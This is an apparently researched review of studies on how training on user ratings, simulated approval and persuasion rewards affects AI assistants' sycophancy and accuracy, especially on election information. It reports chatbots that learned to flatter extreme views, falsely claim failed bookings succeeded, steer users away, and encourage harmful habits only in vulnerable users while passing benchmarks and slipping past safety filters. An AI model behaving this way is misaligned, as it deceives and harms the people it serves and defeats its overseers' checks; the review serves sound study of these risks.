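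The fictional users had clearer and more uniform opinions than real people do, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the effects are probably larger than in ordinary use. Even so, the experiment supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make ChatGPT more sycophantic in some cases. Removing user ratings from training wouldn't solve this, because the profile affects the assistant's answers as it generates them, though training on ratings could have made the model more sensitive to the profile.

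If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear or grow when developers train on preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, with no post-training, and the others came from later stages. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt, and the researchers measured how much the claim changed its answer probabilities.

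Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's opinion more weight than that of a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training changed the strength of these effects but mostly kept their ranking. This deference therefore begins in pretraining, before anyone has rated an answer.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested largely kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave in more often than its base. This behaviour was already present after training on example answers, before the preference stage, so preference training alone doesn't explain it. That stage then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it kept growing through each stage. The people or models that wrote the example answers may already have been accommodating, but Yao and colleagues can't say which part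 of post-training was responsible.

Their results also show that being sure of a fact gives a model limited protection. When nobody objected, post-trained models held their answers much more firmly than base models did. But when the user objected and named another answer, the post-trained OLMo 2 models switched on every question in the fifth they had held most firmly. The theorem depends on how rarely the starting model endorses a false claim once the user has made it. A model can give the correct registration deadline when asked and still abandon it when the voter insists on another date.

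Yao and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and read each answer from a single letter. ChatGPT and its competitors may behave differently, especially when they reason before answering. Still, the pattern rules out ratings as the only source of agreement in these model families. Ratings can strengthen a tendency that came from pretraining or example answers, and Chatbot Arena votes seem capable of doing so on some kinds of claim. Ratings can also weaken that tendency where raters recognise and reward a correction. How much of a commercial assistant's agreeableness comes from its users' ratings is unknown.

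### What voters reward in answers with sources

Besides agreement, ratings might reward citations at the expense of accuracy. Assistants that search the web usually cite their sources, and readers may take the links as a sign that someone has checked the facts. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's votes reflect what the links contain. Between March and May 2025, visitors to the project's website put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants and voted for the better response. The dataset contains about 24,000 conversations and 12,650 votes, from users in 136 countries.

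Responses with more citations tended to win. In a Bradley-Terry model that included features of the responses, the coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, where zero would mean no association. The researchers then used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it in about 800 conversations. Voters favoured citations that were irrelevant to the claim (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as citations that supported it (0.29).

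Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. They may be too rare for a sample of 800 conversations to reveal one, but nothing suggests that voters noticed them and voted against responses containing them. An irrelevant citation could be to a page on a related subject, or to one that says slightly less than the response claims, and a reader has to open the page to find out.

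These are correlations, and a response with more citations may also be better in ways the analysis did not measure. But a reward model trained on the same votes would learn from the same correlations. It would probably give little more credit to a link that supports the claim than to one that doesn't, so an assistant trained on it could raise its score by adding either kind. Miroyan and colleagues did not test this by training either model.

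The votes also reward accuracy to some extent. When the researchers added a model without web access to the comparison, it lost to the search assistants more often than it won, most clearly on factual lookups. Voters can evidently tell, at least some of the time, when an answer is out of date or lacks specifics. They also cared less about length on these questions. A question about a ballot deadline is a factual lookup, so votes may push an assistant towards current information even if they don't push it towards citations that support its claims.

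Raters slightly disfavoured responses that cited Wikipedia and slightly favoured those that cited social media, community blogs or technical sites. The researchers read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad, or too old for questions about current events. The same problems would count against Wikipedia as a source for a list of candidates, but a preference for social media would be less desirable for that task.

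### The small share that concerns politics

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the same dataset to study news citations, a topic closer to public affairs. About 9 percent of the assistants' citations were to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet's political leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared its links on Twitter, and its quality by combining ratings from several organisations and researchers. The cited outlets leaned left overall, and few had low quality ratings.

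In the 1,534 comparisons where both responses cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly associated with votes. Training on these votes would thus create no clear pressure for an assistant to change the leaning of its sources or to cite better outlets. However, the data included so few low-quality outlets that any dislike of them would have been hard to detect. The leaning of an outlet's audience is also only a rough guide to what a particular article says, and an even rougher guide to the slant of the answer that cites it.

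The other studies provide less evidence about politics than their subject might suggest. Shapira and colleagues tested reward models with questions from general knowledge quizzes. The 23.4-point gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found covers moral and interpersonal claims, which include quarrels with landlords and one-sided accounts of absent people. Policy claims would more often count as contested and factual, where the Chatbot Arena gap was 7.8 points. In the personalisation test, political identity was one of six available pressure points, along with others such as professional expertise and moral authority, and the 6.97-point increase is an average over all six.

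Earlier work on where sycophancy comes from did include political opinions. Yao and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A later rerun on OpenAI's base models found little or no such agreement, but it used questions about language research instead of politics. On this evidence, an assistant that agrees with a voter's partisan views may have learned to do so from ordinary text, where people who state a view are often writing for others who share it.

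Votes could still reflect partisan preferences that don't show up in the averages. Yang's analysis does not separate users by their politics, so if liberals prefer answers citing liberal outlets and conservatives prefer answers citing conservative ones, their votes would cancel out. An assistant that remembers a user's politics could learn to cite the outlets that user prefers.

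## Experiments that train models on simulated approval

Public votes show which answers people reward, but not how repeated training on those rewards changes an assistant. Experimenting on the public would be expensive and, for some topics, unethical, so researchers have mostly used language models to play the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published the year before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in conversations involving therapy, bookings, personal advice and politics.

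### Learning from simulated thumbs-up

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, it answered messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for invented users. Another language model, usually a copy of the same Llama model, played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.

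They then trained the chatbot with a variant of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes answers marked good more likely and those marked bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up ratings because it can learn from a single rated answer, whereas most preference training needs two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

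The political users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. They didn't state their politics, so the chatbot had to infer them from the question. One user, for example, worries that screens are crowding out handwriting and mental arithmetic in schools, and asks whether the chatbot agrees. Sycophancy was already high before training, and it rose until the chatbot agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

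This result was close to guaranteed, because the researchers had told the simulated raters that the user would prefer responses matching the user's ideology. The experiment can't show that real voters reward agreement, but it does show that the model's safety training would do little to prevent harmful behaviour if they did. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The result also fits the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, in which training strengthens a tendency the model already has.

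The booking experiment is more relevant to civic information, although it doesn't involve politics. A user asks the chatbot for a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The researchers told the simulated user to dislike errors, but they didn't tell it to enjoy being deceived. The chatbot still learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had failed, or to talk the user out of the trip.

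A voter who can't check a ballot deadline is in much the same position as that customer. But the booking chatbot had access to the truth, while an assistant that gives a wrong deadline may not have the correct one. The closest civic equivalent would be an assistant that searches for this year's deadline, doesn't find it, and gives a date anyway because users dislike hearing that it found nothing.

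Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking system always failed, and in the advice setting, simulated users who took a harmful step then reported enjoying it, which rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The researchers aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

### Singling out a few vulnerable users

Because it was implausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward bad advice, Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. Most rewarded the chatbot for discouraging a self-destructive habit, while a minority rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Each message came with a short profile of the user, and the minority's profiles contained hints that the person was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

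Even when the minority made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This behavior would barely change an average over all users. Training favors it because treating the two groups differently earns more approval than any single policy for both.

The word "gullible" alone might have explained the earlier result, so the researchers ran follow-up tests with equal numbers of users in each group. In one, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned the pattern faster than before. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by how the conversation went. There, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with the vulnerable group and 20 percent of those with the other group.

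Paid raters are less exposed to this, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and more if the assistant has access to earlier conversations.

Williams and colleagues did not test targeting in the political setting. It could happen there only if something in voters' messages predicted that they reward agreement. One possible signal is how open the user seems to disagreement. In real preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating responses when the user seemed less open to it. A model trained on such choices could plausibly learn to correct open-minded voters and humour stubborn ones, though nobody has shown an assistant doing so.

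Standard tests would probably miss this behaviour. The researchers tested their trained chatbots on two sycophancy benchmarks by Sharma and colleagues and a benchmark for toxic language. Scores often didn't change, and when only 2 percent of users had been vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. These benchmarks contain none of the personal cues that set off the behaviour. An audit that asks neutral election questions from a fresh account would probably miss it for the same reason.

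### Where the safeguards failed

A developer could respond by mixing safety examples into the training data. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, but the chatbots scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

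The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in a fourth version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

The reasons differed by setting. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter often failed to recognise this, even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the errors.

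A filter for election answers could check deadlines against official ones, but it would be less effective at detecting when an assistant has learned to avoid the question or leave out an exception the voter would find annoying.

Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The authors attribute this to their method and expect better methods to be more dangerous, which is reasonable but which they did not demonstrate.

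### Competing for simulated voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete with a rival for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

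For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom commented on both and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers kept the majority's choice along with the reasoning that had produced it, discarded the loser, and trained the model to make the winner more likely. In symbols, training minimises

loss = −log P(winner | source)

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the characters thought:

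loss = −log P(winner | source) − λ × Σ log P(comment | source, both versions)

The sum runs over all 20 comments, and λ, which sets their importance, was 1. A comment can reveal which sentence decided a vote that otherwise shows only which version won.

Both methods worked. In the elections task, Qwen beat its untrained version 52.4 percent of the time after rejection fine-tuning, and Llama did so 54.9 percent of the time after text feedback. An automated grader, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages from each model for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

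| Task and harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
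| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the changes in percentage points. The 22.3 percent rise in election disinformation is Qwen's increase from 5.70 to 6.97 percent of speeches, or about 13 more speeches in 1,024. The 188.6 percent rise on social media is Qwen's increase from a low base of 1.66 percent to 4.79 percent. Llama's rate on the social media task fell by more than a quarter.

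The abstract also pairs the 22.3 percent increase in disinformation with a 4.9 percent gain in vote share, but the two figures come from different models. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback, and the disinformation increase is from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. The pairing doesn't exaggerate the paper's case, since Llama's own increase in disinformation was larger, at 26.2 percent.

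### How firm the increases are

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. This time the average change in election disinformation was zero. Qwen's rate fell by 12.0 percent with rejection fine-tuning and rose by 7.9 percent with text feedback, while Llama's rose by 2.0 percent with each method. El and Zou suggest that disinformation may depend on personal details that demographic profiles lack.

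Chance is at least as good an explanation. An untrained model has learned from neither audience, so its rates should be the same in both experiments. Yet untrained Qwen's election disinformation rate was 5.70 percent in one and about 6.6 percent in the other, presumably because the researchers generated fresh speeches. That gap is more than half the size of the headline effect. Llama's improvement on social media looks doubtful for the same reason. Its untrained rate was 7.78 percent in the first experiment and 5.86 percent in the second, but its rate after text feedback was about the same in both (5.53 and 5.66 percent).

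The rise in populism is the best-supported election finding, since it appeared in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The grader looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Voters may reasonably dislike such language, but it isn't false, and it is to be expected in a campaign speech.

"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here. The grader flagged any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, even if it was true. A speech that correctly gave the number of seats in the House would count as disinformation if the candidate's biography didn't mention it, but an invented endorsement would not. The researchers checked the grader by labelling 100 outputs themselves, and agreed with it on 18 of the 20 election disinformation cases. This confirms that the grader could spot added numbers, but not that those numbers were false.

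The audience consisted of characters who voted on speeches for real congressional candidates. The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

One test of the trained models, on sales, used real people. Thirty-eight participants on a survey site compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 percent. So approval from GPT-4o-mini predicted approval from people, at least for electronics. The participants weren't asked to spot false claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise fabrication.

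These results don't carry over directly to assistants, because the speechwriting model was instructed to be as compelling as possible on behalf of a candidate, and an assistant answering a voter has no candidate to promote. The social media task is closer to what assistants do with news, since it involves condensing an article. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model changed the figure to 80, an error that a reader would be unlikely to notice.

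Some developers already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the elections task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe. It accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### What real people's ratings produced

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but they cited a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their factual and coding answers. In a larger, later experiment, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary preferences by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given various chatbots in 2023. In 2025 they brought back 530 of those people to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

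Participants picked their favourite opening response from four models. They chose the model trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual 31.8 percent of the time, the one trained only on the pooled ratings 28.5 percent, the original Llama 22.0 percent, and a version of Llama whose instructions described the user 17.7 percent.

Training on real ratings increased sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by an automated grader. The fine-tuned models also behaved more like a friend and wrote longer, more specific responses. With length held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, and an extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher.

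This supports the direction of the simulated results but not their severity. Half a point falls far short of agreeing with the most extreme views, and people rewarded concrete answers about twice as strongly as agreeable ones. That doesn't quite refute Williams and colleagues, because the training by Kirk and colleagues was gentler. It used a fixed set of old ratings, while the simulated users rated each new version of the chatbot, giving it repeated chances to learn what earned high ratings. The rubric training by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had only a small effect.

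The experiment also showed that the model a participant liked best was often not the one they approached first or wrote to most. The same model ranked first on measures of both preference and behaviour only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice among four models. A developer who switched from training on ratings to training on conversation length could therefore end up with a noticeably different assistant.

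Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographics and self-described values. When the simulated participants held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as people did and favoured sycophantic responses about as much. But they identified an individual's favourite model only 32.3 percent of the time, or 40.1 percent when they could read that person's actual conversations. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8 percent of the time.

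Simulated users therefore seem to represent a group better than an individual, though ranking four models correctly is a modest test. This limitation matters less for El and Zou, who trained on the majority choice of a simulated audience, than for the finding about the vulnerable 2 percent, which depends on differences between individuals. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* also discussed different topics from the real participants and varied much less. A simulated electorate would probably include too few of the unusual questions and local circumstances that make election information hard to provide.

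Half of the conversations in *PRISM-X* were about people's values or controversial topics, which are closer to public affairs than product descriptions are. But the researchers scored style rather than accuracy, and an answer can give a specific ballot deadline that is wrong. Experiments that train models to persuade real participants about politics come closer to testing how training affects accuracy.

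## Experiments on persuasion and political knowledge

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of British adults. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and several universities, tuned some of the chatbots to be more persuasive and checked the factual claims that all of them made. This lets readers see how accuracy changes when developers optimise a model to get a particular response from people.

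### How the persuasion experiments worked

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The studies involved 42,357 people, and the published total of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements on one political issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on the 100-point scale.

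The chatbots argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects from housing to national security. They ran on 19 language models, from a very small Qwen model to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, while others used storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or many high-quality facts.

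Participants could have collected their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent further in conversation than with a 200-word written message, and 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained a month later. Earlier, smaller US studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

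To make the chatbots more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. The reward model learned to predict, from the conversation up to that point, how much the person's opinion would move. In later conversations, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, or 20 in the last study, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method did not change the chatbot itself. Chai's developers had used a similar method to make conversations longer.

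The other method, supervised fine-tuning, did change the chatbot. The researchers trained it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the automated ones (a correlation of 0.84), although every message in the sample came from the same version of GPT-4o. Any claim scoring above 50 counted as accurate, which is a generous threshold.

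### More persuasive, usually less accurate

By this standard, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, though the share varied a good deal by model and method. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| What changed | Models | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
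| Instruction to use facts and evidence | All models for persuasion; GPT-4o (March 2025) and GPT-4.5 for accuracy | +2.29 | −10 to −16 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training | GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model made the Llama chatbots about a third more persuasive, from a starting effect of 7.3 points, but slightly less accurate. The "51 percent" in the paper's abstract seems to come from the best case, Llama 8B, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9 according to the July 2025 preprint. The same method added only 0.63 points to the commercial models' effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to select from.

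Fine-tuning raised accuracy without making the chatbots noticeably more persuasive. Some of the training conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate a more accurate model. If so, training on conversations that persuaded people need not reduce accuracy, as long as the examples are accurate.

Of the eight instructions, the one asking for high-quality facts and evidence reduced accuracy the most. It was also the most persuasive, with an effect 27 percent larger than that of a plain request to persuade. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

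Judging by its date, the March 2025 model in the last row is probably the version that OpenAI staff called GG and restored when they withdrew the HH update. In political arguments it was more persuasive than the August 2024 version and made far more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the training between the two versions, so the result doesn't show whether user ratings contributed to the difference.

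False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims didn't predict a larger effect when the total number of claims was held constant. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Presumably, a model pushed to supply more facts uses up those it has learned well and then adds ones it hasn't.

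The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average conversation. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

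### What opinion change can say about ratings

Developers can optimise for changes in people's opinions, as they can for thumbs-up ratings. Choosing replies to increase opinion change made the Llama models somewhat less accurate, even though nobody had asked for false claims. But ordinary products don't measure opinion change. The researchers measured it by asking people the same questions before and after each conversation, and they didn't train on thumbs-up ratings or time spent.

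The different signals could even conflict. A flattering assistant confirms what the user thinks, while these chatbots were meant to change it. *PRISM-X* found that people reward sycophancy a little, and someone who has just lost an argument with a chatbot might well give it a thumbs-down. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which liking a message often correlated with being persuaded by it, but making a message more likeable didn't necessarily make it more persuasive.

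Participants' sense of how much they had learned correlated with persuasion, much as the number of claims did. If a conversation full of claims feels informative, users may rate it highly, and participants in *PRISM-X* gave higher ratings to more specific answers. Training on ratings could then encourage an assistant to offer more facts than it can get right. Nobody has tested this with an assistant that answers a question without arguing for a side.

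Most political use of chatbots differs from these experiments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot unless they were paid.

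### Learning from a chatbot or a search engine

For people looking for information, the more relevant test is whether they end up knowing more. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Their team included two of the same researchers.

The study began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Thirty-two percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information in the run-up to the election. Of those users, 87 percent considered the chatbots accurate, though this does not show that the answers were correct.

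In the first trial, 1,147 people rated on a seven-point scale their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Afterwards they rated all the statements again, so the two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

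The gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones widened by 0.26 points more on the researched topics than on the other topics. This benefit was almost the same with a chatbot as with search, and chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users.

"The same" slightly overstates the result. The estimated difference between the chatbot and search groups was 0.02 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they took the result as support for equivalence because the interval covers that whole range. Equivalence normally requires the interval to fit inside the range. The trial found no sign of a difference, but its results are consistent with people learning anywhere from about a third less to half more from chatbots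 than from search. They are also consistent with the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse", because that summary compares using a chatbot with not researching the topic at all.

A second trial, with 1,711 people, addresses the concern about ratings more directly. Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view, and compared it with GPT-4o under its ordinary instructions. Participants learned about as much under the special instructions as under the ordinary ones (a difference of 0.03 points, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

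This is good news about sycophancy, with some reservations. An instruction may produce milder flattery than training does, and people told to research a topic probably ask more factual questions than people who want to chat. The average could also hide opposite effects, because a chatbot that affirms users' beliefs would strengthen true beliefs in some people and false ones in others. The four issues were also heavily discussed national ones, on which models are probably more accurate than on local election rules.

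Doing research also increased participants' agreement with progressive statements relative to conservative ones by 0.23 points. The shift was again about the same for chatbot and search engine users, so it need not mean that the chatbots were biased. All of these measurements came straight after the research session, so they can't show how much people remembered on polling day.

### Warning voters about rumours in advance

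In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. The Caltech-led team surveyed 5,432 registered US voters between October 24 and November 4, 2024, and reached 4,385 of them again between November 11 and 15, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election.

Each participant was assigned a rumour about either non-citizens swinging results in Arizona and Nevada or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, and the rest read an article produced with GPT-4o. The chatbot or article refuted the rumours for the treatment group and, for the placebo group, covered voting plans and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours and rated their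 agreement with the articles from 0 to 10.

After participants read the articles, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by about 0.13 points in the treatment group. Linegar and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.32 points immediately and 0.20 points at the second survey, one to three weeks later. Beliefs changed by similar amounts at first among Democrats, independents and Republicans, although Republicans initially believed the rumours far more.

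The treatment also reduced belief in the rumours that participants had *not* been assigned. This reduction was larger, at 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 later, perhaps because participants had just read two articles arguing for their assigned rumours and none for the others. The reduced belief in unassigned rumours suggests that the warnings made people more sceptical of election rumours in general.

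Confidence that votes in the national election would be counted properly rose by 0.16 points, but by the second survey the effect had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Republicans had become much more confident after their candidate won, and that change obscured such a small difference.

The effects are modest, but they come from a few minutes of reading or chatting in the last days of a presidential campaign. They don't show that an ordinary assistant would do the same, because this chatbot followed a script and the researchers had supplied it with the refutations and with facts from the federal cybersecurity agency. It is also unclear whether conversation helped. The article worked about as well against the rumours, though too few people read it for a small difference to be detectable.

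### Scoring the answer and scoring the reader

Audits score an assistant's answers, whereas Luettgau and colleagues and Linegar and colleagues measured what people believed afterwards, which also depends on the reader. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations reduced misconceptions on average, but by 28 percent less when a short message had warned participants that the model was biased against their party. An audit of the facts in those conversations could easily miss this difference.

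An assistant may also get some facts wrong and still leave people better informed overall, because they had known less before or because they doubted the wrong parts. That could explain why the same institute found that accuracy fell sharply under some instructions but found no loss of knowledge in its trials. But the two sets of results neither contradict nor confirm each other, because the persuasion studies scored the chatbots' claims without testing whether participants came to believe the false ones, and the knowledge trials tested beliefs without reporting how accurate the chatbots' answers had been.

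People's own reports of learning are a poor substitute for a test. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), most people who tried a chatbot for comparing political parties said they had gained understanding. Daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used one. The daily users may have been better at getting useful answers, or they may just have liked chatbots. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures changes in knowledge and confidence separately, which makes it possible to identify people who became more confident without becoming better informed.

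Tests of beliefs are also incomplete, because they cover only the statements on the questionnaire. If the questionnaire asks about immigration policy but not registration deadlines, a voter's score could rise even though she learned the wrong deadline. Checking the assistant's answer is safer for deadlines, polling places and ID rules, where a single error can keep someone from voting. Measuring readers' beliefs is much more expensive, but it is worth doing for contested policies, where people pick up and discard many claims over a conversation.

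A developer could also use such a test in training. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model from people's opinions before and after a conversation, and the same method would work with scores on a factual quiz. The reward would then depend on what people learned, whether or not they enjoyed the conversation. The assistant would probably also learn to teach mainly what the quiz covers, so someone would have to keep adding questions about the facts voters need.

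## Audits of election answers before the 2026 US midterms

In the year or so before the midterms of November 3, 2026, at least five organisations put election questions to AI assistants and scored the answers. The main failure rates they reported range from zero to 90 percent. Most of the audits covered the same few products, so differences between the assistants can't explain a range that wide. The organisations asked different questions and used different criteria for failure, so no single rate means much on its own.

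### The test of January 2024

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes an earlier test by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between a newsroom and a research institute. More than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 voter questions to five models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral) and voted in teams on the 130 answers. A majority of the team judged 51 percent of the answers inaccurate, while at least one expert objected to 63 percent, so even specialists with time to look things up didn't always agree on what counted as an error.

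GPT-4 got about one answer in five wrong, Claude nearly half, and the other three models more than 60 percent. No model gave the correct answer that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. Four of the five gave a registration deadline for Nevada that was weeks before the election, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. Inaccurate answers were also longer on average than accurate ones, which is a concern because Search Arena's voters tended to favour longer answers, though less so for factual lookups.

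The 2026 rates are much lower than the 51 percent that Angwin and colleagues found. Some of the difference is surely progress, since assistants now routinely search the web before they answer. But Angwin and colleagues used a small sample of questions and don't claim that it was representative, so the difference may not all be progress.

### Five audits side by side

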